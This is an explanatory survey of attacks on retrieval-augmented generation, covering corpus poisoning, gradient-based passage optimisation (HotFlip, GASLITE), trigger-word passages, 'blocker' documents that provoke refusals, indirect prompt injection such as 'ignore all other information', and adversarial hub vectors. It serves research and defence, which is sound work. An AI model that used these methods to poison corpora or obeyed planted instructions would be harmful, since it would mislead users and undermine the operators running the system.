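# Poisoned and low-quality documents in retrieval-augmented generation

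## What decides which passages a model reads?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a store of documents for text relevant to a question and gives that text to a language model, which then writes the answer. Developers adopted this design because a language model on its own has no information newer than its training data, generates false claims and has gaps in specialist fields. The search step supplies recent or private material without retraining the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity as examples, and companies also run RAG assistants over their own files.

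For each question, a search selects a few passages for the model from a store that may hold millions. If some of those passages are false or irrelevant, the answer can suffer even when the model works as intended. Text planted by an attacker and text that is just badly written can do similar damage, but only if the search selects it.

### From documents to passages

The corpus is the set of texts that the search step can return. Software usually cuts a long document into passages, which the system stores, scores and returns separately. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) describes passages as consecutive stretches of a document with a fixed number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* gives a default passage length of 800 tokens, 400 of which overlap with the previous passage. OpenAI set 26 August 2026 as the shutdown date for that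 interface, but its *Vector Stores* reference page gives the same two numbers. With this much overlap, nearly every sentence of a long document is in two passages, so one document can take more than one place in the results.

An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) chosen so that related texts lie close together. A vector database stores these vectors with an index, a structure for finding the nearest ones quickly. All of this happens before a user asks a question.

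When a question arrives, the system embeds it too, using either the same model or a second one trained alongside the first. That training determines which passages count as "close" to the question. Developers train some of these models on pairs of questions and matching passages, and others on text without such pairs (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*). A high score therefore means that a passage resembles text that goes with the question. The system calculates the score without checking whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

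### How the retriever scores a passage

The retriever is the component that scores passages against the question. A dense retriever compares embeddings, usually by one of two formulas. Write q for the embedding of the question and p for the embedding of a passage, each with d numbers:

- Dot product: q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d
- Cosine similarity: cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖), where ‖q‖ = √(q₁² + … + q_d²) is the length of the vector

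Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. The dot product also grows with their length. For a query vector q = (1, 2) and a passage vector p = (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and the cosine is 0.8. Doubling the passage vector to (4, 2) raises the dot product to 8 but leaves the cosine at 0.8. If a model gives all its vectors length 1, the two formulas agree. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) attacked nine embedding models and found that those using the dot product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity.

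The retriever ranks the passages by score and keeps the k highest. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the step in one line, with E for the embedding model, σ for either formula and D₁ to D_N for the passages of the corpus D:

R(q, D) = Top_k { σ(E(q), E(D₁)), …, σ(E(q), E(D_N)) }

Here q is the question itself, before embedding. The k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k, go into the prompt of the generator, the language model that writes the answer, together with the question and some fixed instructions. A passage at rank k + 1 has no effect on that answer. Some systems trim the top-k further before building the prompt. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the passages that a retriever returns from the subset that the software inserts into the prompt.

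A lexical retriever compares words instead of embeddings. It usually scores passages with BM25, which raises a passage's score for each word it shares with the question. Rare words add more than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. Hybrid search runs a lexical and a dense search in parallel and merges the two ranked lists. Microsoft's *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)* explains a common merging method, which scores a passage higher the nearer it is to the top of each list. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide describes an option for developers to weight one list more heavily than the other.

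Reranking scores the top results of the first search again, more finely. Dense search embeds the question and passage separately, which is fast because the passage embeddings already exist. A reranker can be a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and passage together, which Cui and Liu describe as more accurate but requiring a lot of computation. Reranking only reorders the candidates from the first search, so it cannot recover a passage that search didn't return.

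### Why places are scarce

Every extra passage uses tokens and takes time. OpenAI tells developers that a lower limit on results reduces both but may worsen the answer. By default, its older interface allowed GPT-4 models 20 chunks and 16,000 tokens, which is exactly enough for 20 chunks of 800 tokens. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) set k, the number of passages retrieved, to 5 in most of their experiments. The corpora are far larger. One that Zou and colleagues attacked held 2,681,468 texts, so retrieving five would select about two in every million.

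An invented example shows what a few added passages can do. Suppose k = 5 and the top five passages in a clean corpus score 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71. The passages at 0.76 and 0.71 are gold passages, meaning they contain the correct answer. Now suppose someone adds intruders to the corpus.

| Place | Clean corpus | Two intruders at 0.80 | Five intruders at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 intruder |
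| 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 intruder | 0.85 intruder |
| 3 | 0.76 gold | 0.80 intruder | 0.85 intruder |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 intruder |
| 5 | 0.71 gold | 0.76 gold | 0.85 intruder |

The two intruders at 0.80 push out one gold passage and leave the other in fifth place. A third at the same score would push out that one too. Five at 0.85 push out all the original passages. To crowd out a passage this way, an intruder only has to score higher than the passage currently in last place, here 0.71. It does not have to be the best match in the corpus. A minimum score would not help, since the intruders score higher than the gold passages. Raising k to 10 would bring both gold passages back in either case, but enough additional intruders would push them out again.

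Non-malicious passages also take up places in the top-k results when they score well without containing the answer. Some passages, known as hubs, appear in the top-k for far more questions than others do.

### Who can write to the corpus

A poisoned passage is one that someone added to the corpus so that it would be retrieved and do harm. The attacker needs a way to add text, which is easy to get in many systems. Anyone with a website can add text to a corpus drawn from the web, and anyone who can edit Wikipedia or post on Reddit can add text to one drawn from those sites. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that a malicious editor could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Shafran and colleagues point to reviews and customer feedback, which companies also feed into such systems. A coworker with write access to a shared drive can poison an internal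 assistant. Chaudhari and colleagues note that when the corpus consists of files on a user's own computer, a spam email or a malicious download can deliver the poisoned document.

Suppliers of ready-made datasets have more control over retrieval than any of these. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, that come with their embeddings already computed. A supplier can set the numbers in these embeddings directly and attach any text to them, whereas a wiki editor controls only the text and the embedding model determines the numbers.

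Published attacks mostly assume that the attacker can add passages but not delete or rewrite other people's. The score matters so much because the attacker cannot remove the gold passage and has to outrank or outweigh it. It is less clear how many real deployments would let an attacker add passages. *ToxicRAG* (2026), an attack that adds one document per question, assumes write access and does not specify which systems would grant it.

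### What the attacker knows

Researchers call an attack black-box if the attacker cannot see inside the models, and white-box if the attacker has the models' parameters. The term "black-box" covers quite different situations. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker knows neither the system's internals nor what users will ask, and may insert only one document. In *ToxicRAG*, the attacker knows the target questions, and the paper describes its setting as black-box but not free of knowledge. Shafran and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know k or which models are running, but who knows the exact wording of the question and can query the system repeatedly, editing their own document between attempts.

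An attacker who knows the embedding model can compute a passage's similarity to likely questions before planting it. Ben-Tov and Sharif defend the assumption that attackers know the model by pointing to the popularity of public models. By February 2025, users had downloaded one of them, MiniLM-L6, more than 300 million times from Hugging Face, and seven of the ten best retrievers at the time were open source. The attacker probably needs to know the exact model, at least when tuning passages closely to one retriever. When Zhong and colleagues tried such passages on a similar model, it retrieved one for fewer than 0.5% of questions, and models of a different family retrieved none. An attacker who knows the question can more easily write a text on the same subject, which will score reasonably well with almost any retriever.

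An attacker with the most access has a copy of the stored vectors and can see where documents cluster and where there are none. Li and colleagues tested complete and partial copies, and found that with a tenth of the vectors, the attack had more than half the effect it had with all of them.

### One question, one topic or any question

Attacks also differ in how many questions they target. Zou and colleagues pick individual questions in advance and choose a wrong answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" This is the easiest case, and Ben-Tov and Sharif object that it is unrealistic for search, where an attacker does not control how a user phrases a question.

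They prefer to target a topic. For example, the attacker has a sample of questions about Harry Potter and wants the retriever to return the passage for other questions on that topic. Chaudhari and colleagues instead use a trigger, so that the retriever should return the passage only when a question contains a chosen name, such as that of the basketball player LeBron James. The broadest attacks target any question. Zhong and colleagues tried this with 50-token passages, and Li and colleagues tried it with planted vectors.

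Researchers have given the wider targets substantial attention. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 papers that mainly present attacks. In 33 of them the attacker fixes the target beforehand, and in 31 the attacker seeks a broad effect on unknown future questions or on records not yet seen. The 31 include attacks that extract private documents, which is a different problem from poisoning.

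### What the attack does to the answer

The attack by Zou and colleagues aims to make the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker. Shafran and colleagues instead use a poisoned passage, called a blocker document, to make the system decline to answer, ostensibly because it lacks information or because answering would be unsafe. They argue that a refusal is harder to detect as an attack than a false answer, because language models refuse often and nobody can fact-check a refusal.

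The third outcome is a useless context. The passages Zhong and colleagues made were mostly unnatural strings of tokens, tuned for retrieval rather than meaning. Zou and colleagues observe that such text cannot steer a model towards a chosen answer. But it can still take up places in the top-k, and if it fills enough of them, the generator has to rely on what it learned in training or decline to answer.

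A published attack success rate is the share of targeted questions for which the attacker's goal is met, so its meaning depends on which of these goals is used. Zou and colleagues count a success when the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Zhong and colleagues count one when at least one poisoned passage appears among the top 20, though the other 19 may be unpoisoned. An attack with a 90% success rate by the second measure may therefore harm users much less than one with the same rate by the first.

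### Poisoning the corpus and poisoning the training data

Data poisoning, in the older sense, means tampering with a model's training examples, which damages its parameters. Corpus poisoning leaves the retriever and generator unchanged and alters only what the search can find. Zou and colleagues consider this more practical, because an attacker would have trouble corrupting a model that a company such as Meta or Google trains and releases, but may be able to add a document just by editing a web page. The change takes effect as soon as the system indexes the new text. It is also easier to undo, because an operator who finds the passage can delete it, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

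Some attacks use both a compromised retriever and planted passages. In TrojanRAG, which Tran and colleagues describe, the attacker trains the retriever to fetch passages the attacker controls when a question contains a trigger.

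## How can a passage be written to rank first?

An attacker who knows a question in advance can copy it into the poisoned passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this for 50 questions from MS MARCO, a test collection of real search queries and 8.8 million web passages. The passage reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of the questions, depending on the embedding model. Copying fails on most models when the attacker knows only the subject of the question and not its wording. Researchers then use optimisation, in which a program searches for the words that produce the highest score. Zhong and colleagues introduced this method for corpus poisoning, and many later attacks change one part of it.

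### Aiming at the average question

Zhong and colleagues start from a sample Q of questions like those that users will ask. They then look for the passage a with the highest average similarity to the sample:

a* = arg max_a (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} E_q(q) · E_p(a)

Here |Q| is the number of questions, and E_q and E_p are the models that embed questions and passages. An average of dot products equals a single dot product with the average vector, so the objective can be shortened:

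a* = arg max_a c · E_p(a), where c = (1/|Q|) Σ_{q∈Q} E_q(q)

The vector c is the centroid, or average, of the questions' embeddings. The attacker wants a text whose embedding scores as high as possible against c.

One passage cannot be close to every question if the questions differ widely. Suppose two questions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model gives every vector length 1. The best compromise is a passage at (0.71, 0.71), which scores 0.71 for each question. If the passage in last place scores 0.8 for both, the compromise ranks for neither. Two poisoned passages, one per question, could each score up to 1. Zhong and colleagues therefore sort the questions into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each vector with the nearest of several centres, and write one passage per group. (The k in k-means is the number of groups and has nothing to do with top-k.)

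### Replacing one token at a time

Finding a text whose embedding is close to the centroid is hard, even though the centroid itself is easy to compute. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) calculates that there are about 10¹³⁵ possible 30-token passages with a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens. Zhong and colleagues search this space with HotFlip, a method other researchers developed to fool text classifiers.

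The search starts from an ordinary passage. At each step it picks a random position i, which holds the token tᵢ, and looks for a better token t′ to put there. Running the embedding model on every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so HotFlip estimates the effect from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the token's input vector would raise the score fastest. Write s(a) for the average similarity and e(t) for the input vector of token t. The first-order approximation is:

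s(a′) ≈ s(a) + (e(t′) − e(tᵢ)) · ∇s(a)

where a′ is the passage after the swap and the gradient ∇s(a) is taken with respect to e(tᵢ). The terms s(a) and e(tᵢ) are the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates only requires e(t′) · ∇s(a), which one multiplication gives for the whole vocabulary.

The estimate is rough because swapping a word is not a small change. Su and colleagues found that the estimate ranked the best token first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. The program therefore computes the true score for a shortlist of candidates and keeps the best one only if it improves the passage. Zhong and colleagues repeated this 5,000 times for each 50-token passage.

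### How often the passages reach the top 20

Zhong and colleagues wrote passages using one set of questions and tested the passages on other questions. Besides MS MARCO, they used Natural Questions, which has 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. They attacked five dense retrievers. Contriever was trained on text without question-passage pairs, and Contriever-MS is the same model after further training on MS MARCO. The other three, ANCE and two versions of DPR, were trained on question-passage pairs.

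Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas later reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025). The table shows the share of unseen Natural Questions queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top 20.

| Retriever | 1 passage, original | 1 passage, re-run | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
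| Contriever-MS | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the original attack succeeded on at least half the questions for each of these models.

Most of the results replicated, with Contriever-MS as the main exception. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas suspect that a typing error caused the 0.5%, but they received no reply when they asked. A single typing error would not also explain the gap on MS MARCO, where 50 passages reached 34.9% of questions in the original and 95.3% in the re-run.

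In the re-run, the attack took about four hours on one graphics processor to generate each passage. Scoring each candidate against the centroid of a batch of questions and using batch processing cut this to 15 minutes. The faster version was slightly less effective against the two Contriever models and more effective against DPR and ANCE. With a single passage, its success depended heavily on the random starting text.

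The passages also worked on subjects far from those of the questions used to write them. Fifty passages that Zhong and colleagues wrote from Natural Questions were retrieved for 94.1% of questions in FiQA, a financial collection, and 69.6% in ArguAna, a collection of arguments, which was the lowest figure. They ran this test only on Contriever, the weakest of their retrievers. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas used no questions and instead aimed their passages at the centroids of groups of passages from the corpus. Against both Contriever models, poisoned passages amounting to 0.01% of the corpus were retrieved for over 80% of questions in FiQA and ArguAna. ArguAna has 8,674 texts, so 0.01% is about one passage. The attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer retriever.

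### Why some retrievers resist

Vector length probably explains much of Contriever's weakness, though Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas offer this as an intuition they have not yet tested. All the retrievers in their reproduction study use the dot product, which grows with the length of the passage vector. In the attack without questions, poisoned passages for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, against 1.69 for normal passages. At that length, a passage with a cosine of only 0.2 to the question scores as high as a normal passage that points in exactly the same direction as the question. For Dragon+, the average lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, so the attacker gained very little.

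Length cannot fully explain the differences in vulnerability, because models that use cosine similarity, which ignores length, also differ. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a correlation between vulnerability and anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to point in similar directions. Training on question-passage pairs may also help, and DPR and ANCE resisted attacks better than Contriever. But the strongest evidence for this was the 0.5% figure for Contriever-MS, which did not replicate.

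Two other designs make a broad attack harder. ColBERT stores several vectors per passage, so a single token changes the score less. Fifty passages of 50 tokens reached 11.5% of questions, and lengthening them to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%. The other design, BM25, compares words. When Zhong and colleagues optimised passages for it, the search produced texts such as "what" repeated 50 times, and none reached the top 20. This fits how BM25 works, since the words that groups of questions share are common and add little to the score. The result doesn't cover an attacker who knows the question and can copy its rare words.

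### Better searches, and attacks without questions

HotFlip wastes effort because it picks token positions at random and can keep returning to one where no replacement helps. Su and colleagues instead shortlist the most promising tokens from every position and move on to the next-best candidates when none of them improves the passage. On ANCE, one passage made this way reached 80.9% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 65.7% for HotFlip, and 93.6% of MS MARCO queries, compared with 76.2%. On the DPR version trained on Natural Questions, their method reached 2.2% and HotFlip reached 2.0%.

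These rates look far higher than those in the table, where one HotFlip passage reached 1.0% of questions on ANCE. Su and colleagues searched only 10,000 passages sampled from each corpus. Their passages were also shorter, but corpus size is the more likely reason for the gap, because the 20th-best passage among 10,000 is usually a worse match than the 20th-best among 2.7 million, so a poisoned passage needs a lower score to displace it. Their comparison between methods is still fair, since they tested every method on the same sample. On Contriever, even random candidate tokens achieved 80.2%.

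In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) slightly shift the embeddings of a document that already ranks well, instead of swapping its tokens, then use a second model to turn the shifted embeddings back into text. Training rewards text that stays close to the original vector and shares few tokens with the original document. The resulting document is meaningless to a reader but has nearly the same embedding as a useful one. The attacker needs the original document and the retriever's parameters, but doesn't need any questions.

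Each document took about two minutes to generate, around a quarter of the time accelerated HotFlip needed. The text was also much easier for a language model to predict, with a perplexity of 231 on Natural Questions, against 8,022 for HotFlip. But the document reached the top ten for only 49% of those questions, compared with 77% for HotFlip's. On other retrievers, the new documents did better than HotFlip's on most datasets, although DPR and RankLLaMA, which is built on a large language model, were less vulnerable than the rest.

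Li, Lupart and colleagues also report an "attack success rate", but they define it differently from Zhong and colleagues. They count a success when the poisoned document outranks the lowest-scoring relevant document, which is easy when a question has many relevant documents. The rate was 98.4% on one collection with about 95 relevant documents per question, and 4.3% on Quora, which has 1.6 per question. The rates of top-ten appearances were much closer, at 43% and 32%.

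### One concept or one trigger word

The embeddings of questions about one topic are closer together than those of randomly chosen questions, so a single passage can match more of them. Ben-Tov and Sharif designed their attack, GASLITE, for this case. It keeps the attacker's message at the start of the passage and optimises the 100 tokens after it. GASLITE changes several tokens per step and averages the gradient over slightly different versions of the passage. Because an attacker can only submit text, it also checks that the tokens stay the same when they are converted to text and tokenised again. On three of the nine embedding models, HotFlip passages made without this check reached the top ten less often than copies of the question.

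For each of eight concepts, Ben-Tov and Sharif used half of the related MS MARCO queries to write ten passages, about one in a million of that corpus, and tested them on the other half. On six of nine retrievers, at least one poisoned passage ranked in the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries, averaged over the concepts. On the Contriever models, a single passage ranked in the top ten for all of them. The attack was much harder when queries could be on any subject. 100 passages then reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries on most models, and a single passage did so for none.

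To measure how much GASLITE could still improve, the experiments also used vectors placed exactly at the centroids, without looking for text that would produce them. GASLITE achieved most of what these ideal vectors did. A broad attack therefore seems to be limited mainly by how the questions are spread out, and a better search would not remove that limit. Adversarial hubs also rely on a well-placed vector, and they can rank first for unrelated questions.

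A passage tied to a trigger word must also score low for every question without the word, so that ordinary users and testers are unlikely to see it. Chaudhari and colleagues tried triggers such as "nfl" and "disney" on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The retriever missed the passage for 0% to 16.7% of the questions, depending on the word and the attacker's aim. The retriever was again Contriever, so these figures are probably close to the best an attacker could achieve.

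### Why a hidden instruction has to be retrieved first

Attackers can also hide an instruction in a document, hoping that a language model will follow it, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The instruction has no effect unless the retriever selects the document, and an instruction such as "ignore all other information" resembles hardly any user's question.

Chang, Bao and colleagues point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most earlier tests avoided the problem of getting the malicious text retrieved. Some put the instruction in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email, and others used a corpus with a single malicious text. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction in 11 standard collections and asked up to 100 ordinary questions of each, retrieving five passages per question. The retriever never returned the instruction. After they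 added a few tokens optimised to match a known question, the same instruction reached the top five almost every time on most of the collections.

The exceptions depended on how well the legitimate passages matched the question. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best clean passage had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. Corpus size had no visible effect across the 11 collections. This is consistent with the difference between 10,000 and 2.7 million passages, because sampling a corpus removes good matches for its questions, whereas a large collection may hold few to begin with. Operators can therefore expect attacks to succeed most often on questions that their corpus covers poorly.

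### Hiding a passage instead

The same mathematics can be used to lower a document's rank. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to push an existing document out of the results by adding ten tokens to it. Their attacker resembles a Wikipedia contributor or a Reddit commenter, who can add to someone else's page but doesn't know the retriever, the corpus or the questions. The attack uses a freely available language model to generate likely questions, then moves the document away from them. If it works, a gold passage drops out of the results without another document having to displace it, and a reranker cannot bring it back.

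Li, Cao and colleagues altered every correct document in four collections and measured Recall@25, which depends on whether the correct documents appear among the first 25 results. It fell modestly, by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points, on six of seven retrievers. They suggest that harmless edits might have a similar effect. In one of their comparison attacks, they asked a language model to write text that would lower a document's rank, but the additions usually raised it, probably because the model kept to the subject.

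The seventh retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, hardly changed, and Li, Cao and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it to withstand inserted text. If so, the protection is narrow. Ben-Tov and Sharif, who had access to the model's parameters, found it about as vulnerable to GASLITE as the average retriever they tested. Chang and colleagues, who worked without the parameters, got their text into its top five results for every FiQA question they tried.

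### Rank, readable text and knowledge of the retriever

A passage that has to include a set message has fewer tokens free to raise its score. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy slogan at the start of their passages, the success rate of a single passage on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7%, and that of ten passages from 98.1% to 59.6%. Making the text readable restricts the choice of tokens further, but perplexity filters are designed to detect strange text. Readability may reduce success less than it appears to, since Ben-Tov and Sharif report that versions of GASLITE adapted to common filters kept most of their success.

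Knowing the question makes it much easier to write a passage that ranks highly, reads naturally and makes a false claim. The attacker can repeat the question in one sentence and use the rest of the passage for the claim, without knowing anything about the retriever. The simpler form of PoisonedRAG does this. An attacker with paid access to the embedding model can also tune the text to rank more reliably, which Chang and colleagues did on OpenAI's model for as little as $0.21 per question. The tuned text carried over only partly to other models. Text tuned on OpenAI's model reached the top five for an average of 74% of questions across eight models, but text tuned on any of the other seven worked on OpenAI's for at most 30%.

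Attacks are much less effective when the attacker knows neither the questions nor the retriever. HotFlip passages almost never transfer from one retriever to another, as Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas confirmed with seven models. When Li, Cao and colleagues reversed their own attack to promote one randomly chosen document for unrelated questions, the document's Recall@50 rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%.

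## Why do some vectors win for unrelated queries?

Attacks on a wide range of questions try to place a passage's embedding near an average of other embeddings. This works because of a general property of high-dimensional data, which also makes some ordinary passages appear in search results disproportionately often.

### Counting how often a passage appears

The k-occurrence of a passage x, written N_k(x), is the number of queries in a given set that have x in their top k results. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) studies the case where every point in a data set serves as a query for the others. The n queries return nk results in total, so the average k-occurrence is exactly k, and one point can appear more than k times only if others appear fewer than k times.

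To measure how unequal the counts are, they use skewness:

S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. Cubing the deviations keeps their signs and magnifies the large ones, so a few very high counts make S large. Suppose ten queries each return one passage from a store of ten. If three passages appear twice, four appear once and three never appear, S is 0. If one passage appears all ten times, μ is 1, σ is 3 and S is 72/27, or about 2.7. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that in data without hubs, most counts lie near k and the skewness is close to 0.

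A document store usually holds far more passages than a test has queries. With k = 5, a thousand queries return at most 5,000 distinct passages, so in a store of 100,000 at least 95,000 never appear, with or without hubs. Very high retrieval counts are therefore more informative than counts of zero.

### Why many dimensions produce hubs

Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution and counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.06 in 20 and 19.21 in 100. Text embeddings typically have several hundred dimensions.

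Some vectors win for unrelated queries because they lie slightly closer than most to the mean of the data, which makes them closer on average to all the other vectors. For points drawn from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the average distance from the mean is about √d, while the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.71. In 100 dimensions, nearly all the points therefore lie in a thin shell about 10 units from the mean. Radovanović and colleagues compared a point at the usual distance from the mean with one two standard deviations closer. They proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, the difference between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps growing. In 100 dimensions, these averages are about 14.1 and 13.1. A gap of 1 is large because the distances from either point have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so the inner point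 is among the nearest neighbours of many others.

Points slightly outside the shell are further from everything, so they appear in few or no lists. Radovanović and colleagues call them antihubs. As a result, even a correct and well-written passage may rarely be retrieved.

In low-dimensional spaces, geometry limits how many points can share a nearest neighbour. A point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others on a line, five in a plane and eleven in three-dimensional space. The limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is too high to matter for embeddings.

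Hubs are less extreme in real data than in random data because the dimensions of real data depend on each other. Across 50 real data sets, the skewness in how often points appeared as nearest neighbours had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with an estimate of how many dimensions vary independently. Real data also forms clusters, and hubs tended to lie near the centre of a cluster rather than the centre of the whole data set.

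*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) found the same pattern in a widely used family of text embedding models. With k = 10, four ready-made models had a skewness of 6.6 to 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, but only about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Using their own models, Nielsen and Hansen found that some of the largest hubs in the forum collection were blank texts. Of 268 texts that were empty or contained only spaces, ten were among the nearest neighbours of more than 100 other texts, and 252 were among the nearest neighbours of none. Blank texts should all have nearly the same embedding, so the way the software breaks ties probably explains this split.

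Radovanović and colleagues also found that hubs do not appear under cosine similarity when points are normally distributed and centred on zero, because no direction is then more central than any other.

### A model with one shared direction

Text embeddings are usually not centred on zero. Even unrelated texts tend to point partly the same way, which is anisotropy. A simplified model, invented for this explanation, isolates the effect. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part and a topic part:

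embedding = a·m + b·u, with a² + b² = 1

The unit vector m is the same for all texts. The unit vector u depends on the topic and is at right angles to m. Take a query and a passage, and let c be the cosine similarity of their topic vectors. Since m · u = 0, the score is:

(a·m + b·u_q) · (a·m + b·u_p) = a² + b²c

A vector placed exactly at m has no topic, and it scores a with every query. It beats the passage when

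a > a² + (1 − a²)c, which simplifies to c < a/(1 + a)

With a = 0.6, the limit on c is 0.375. The vector at m scores 0.60 for every query, so it beats a passage with c = 0.3, which scores 0.552, and loses to one with c = 0.5, which scores 0.68. It can beat ordinary passages on unrelated queries because it points entirely in the direction that all queries share, while an ordinary passage points partly towards its own topic, which adds nothing to its score for queries on other topics.

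| Shared part a | Score of two unrelated texts (c = 0) | The vector at m beats passages with c below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

The limit rises with a but never reaches 0.5, so a vector at m cannot displace passages that match the query's topic closely. It enters the top-k only when fewer than k passages score above the limit. With a = 0, it has no advantage over unrelated passages, as in the exception above.

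Real retrievers seem to be well within the range where this matters. In a study of vectors planted in ready-made datasets, Li and colleagues measured how much higher a vector in the average direction scores than the average passage does. The gap was 0.23 or 0.24 for three embedding models on HotpotQA. In the model, this gap is a − a², which is at most 0.25, so a gap of 0.24 means that a is either 0.4 or 0.6.

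Researchers also use "anisotropy" for embeddings that vary mostly along a few directions. In the theory of Li and colleagues, this kind of anisotropy has the opposite effect. If the topic vectors all lie along a few axes, more passages happen to have a high c with any given query, so more of them outscore the vector at m. The correlation with vulnerability that Ben-Tov and Sharif found fits the theory because it concerns a shared direction.

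### One photograph for 21,000 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, gave the first large demonstration that an attacker can make a hub on purpose. They used ImageBind, a model that embeds pictures and text in the same space, to search 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions as queries. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then slightly changed the pixels of an arbitrary photograph so that its embedding pointed as closely as possible towards that average. The altered photograph ranked first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

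Zhang and colleagues made 100 such hubs. On average, a hub ranked first for 85.1% of captions and in the top ten for 99.0%. The share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. But the correct photograph was still in the top ten for 79.8%, down from 81.0%, because one hub takes only one place. A hub would therefore do much more damage in a system that uses only the best match than in one that passes ten results to a generator.

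Pictures and captions occupy different parts of the embedding space, which makes this attack unusually easy. Captions had an average similarity of only 0.311 to their own photographs. The altered photograph reached 0.392, so it was closer to a typical caption than the correct picture was. A vector exactly at the captions' centre would have reached 0.454. The simplified model gives nearly the same result. The average similarity between two captions was 0.219, which corresponds to a² in the model, so a vector at m would score √0.219, or 0.47.

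When both the queries and the stored items were pictures, hubs ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model. In the most resistant case, the adversarial hub ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural one. Ordinary RAG also uses a single medium, comparing text with text, so the caption results probably overstate how often a single hub could rank first there.

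Zhang and colleagues also tried aiming the hub at the most central real caption in their sample instead of at the average. The share of captions for which the hub ranked first fell from 85.1% to 11.8%.

### Planting vectors in the empty centre

The Black-Hole Attack of Li and colleagues uses the same empty region in text collections. It inserts vectors directly, without first finding a text that would produce them. Li and colleagues found almost no stored vectors near their centroid. When they sorted the vectors into clusters, the centre of each cluster was nearly empty too.

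Li and colleagues start from the total variance V of the embeddings, summed over all dimensions. The squared distance from a stored vector to the centroid is about V, and the squared distance between two stored vectors is about 2V because both vary. A typical vector is therefore about √2 times as far from another typical vector as from the centroid. But the planted vector has to be closer to the query than the nearest stored vectors, and the nearest one is likely to be closer in a larger database. For normally distributed data, Li and colleagues prove that the centroid stays closer as long as the data varies in enough independent directions. The number of directions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

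In tests on real embeddings, the global centroid lost its advantage as the database grew from 100 to 100,000 vectors. Dividing the data into clusters of about 100 vectors restored it. More than 84% of vectors by Euclidean distance, and more than 74% by cosine, were then closer to the centre of a cluster than to any stored vector.

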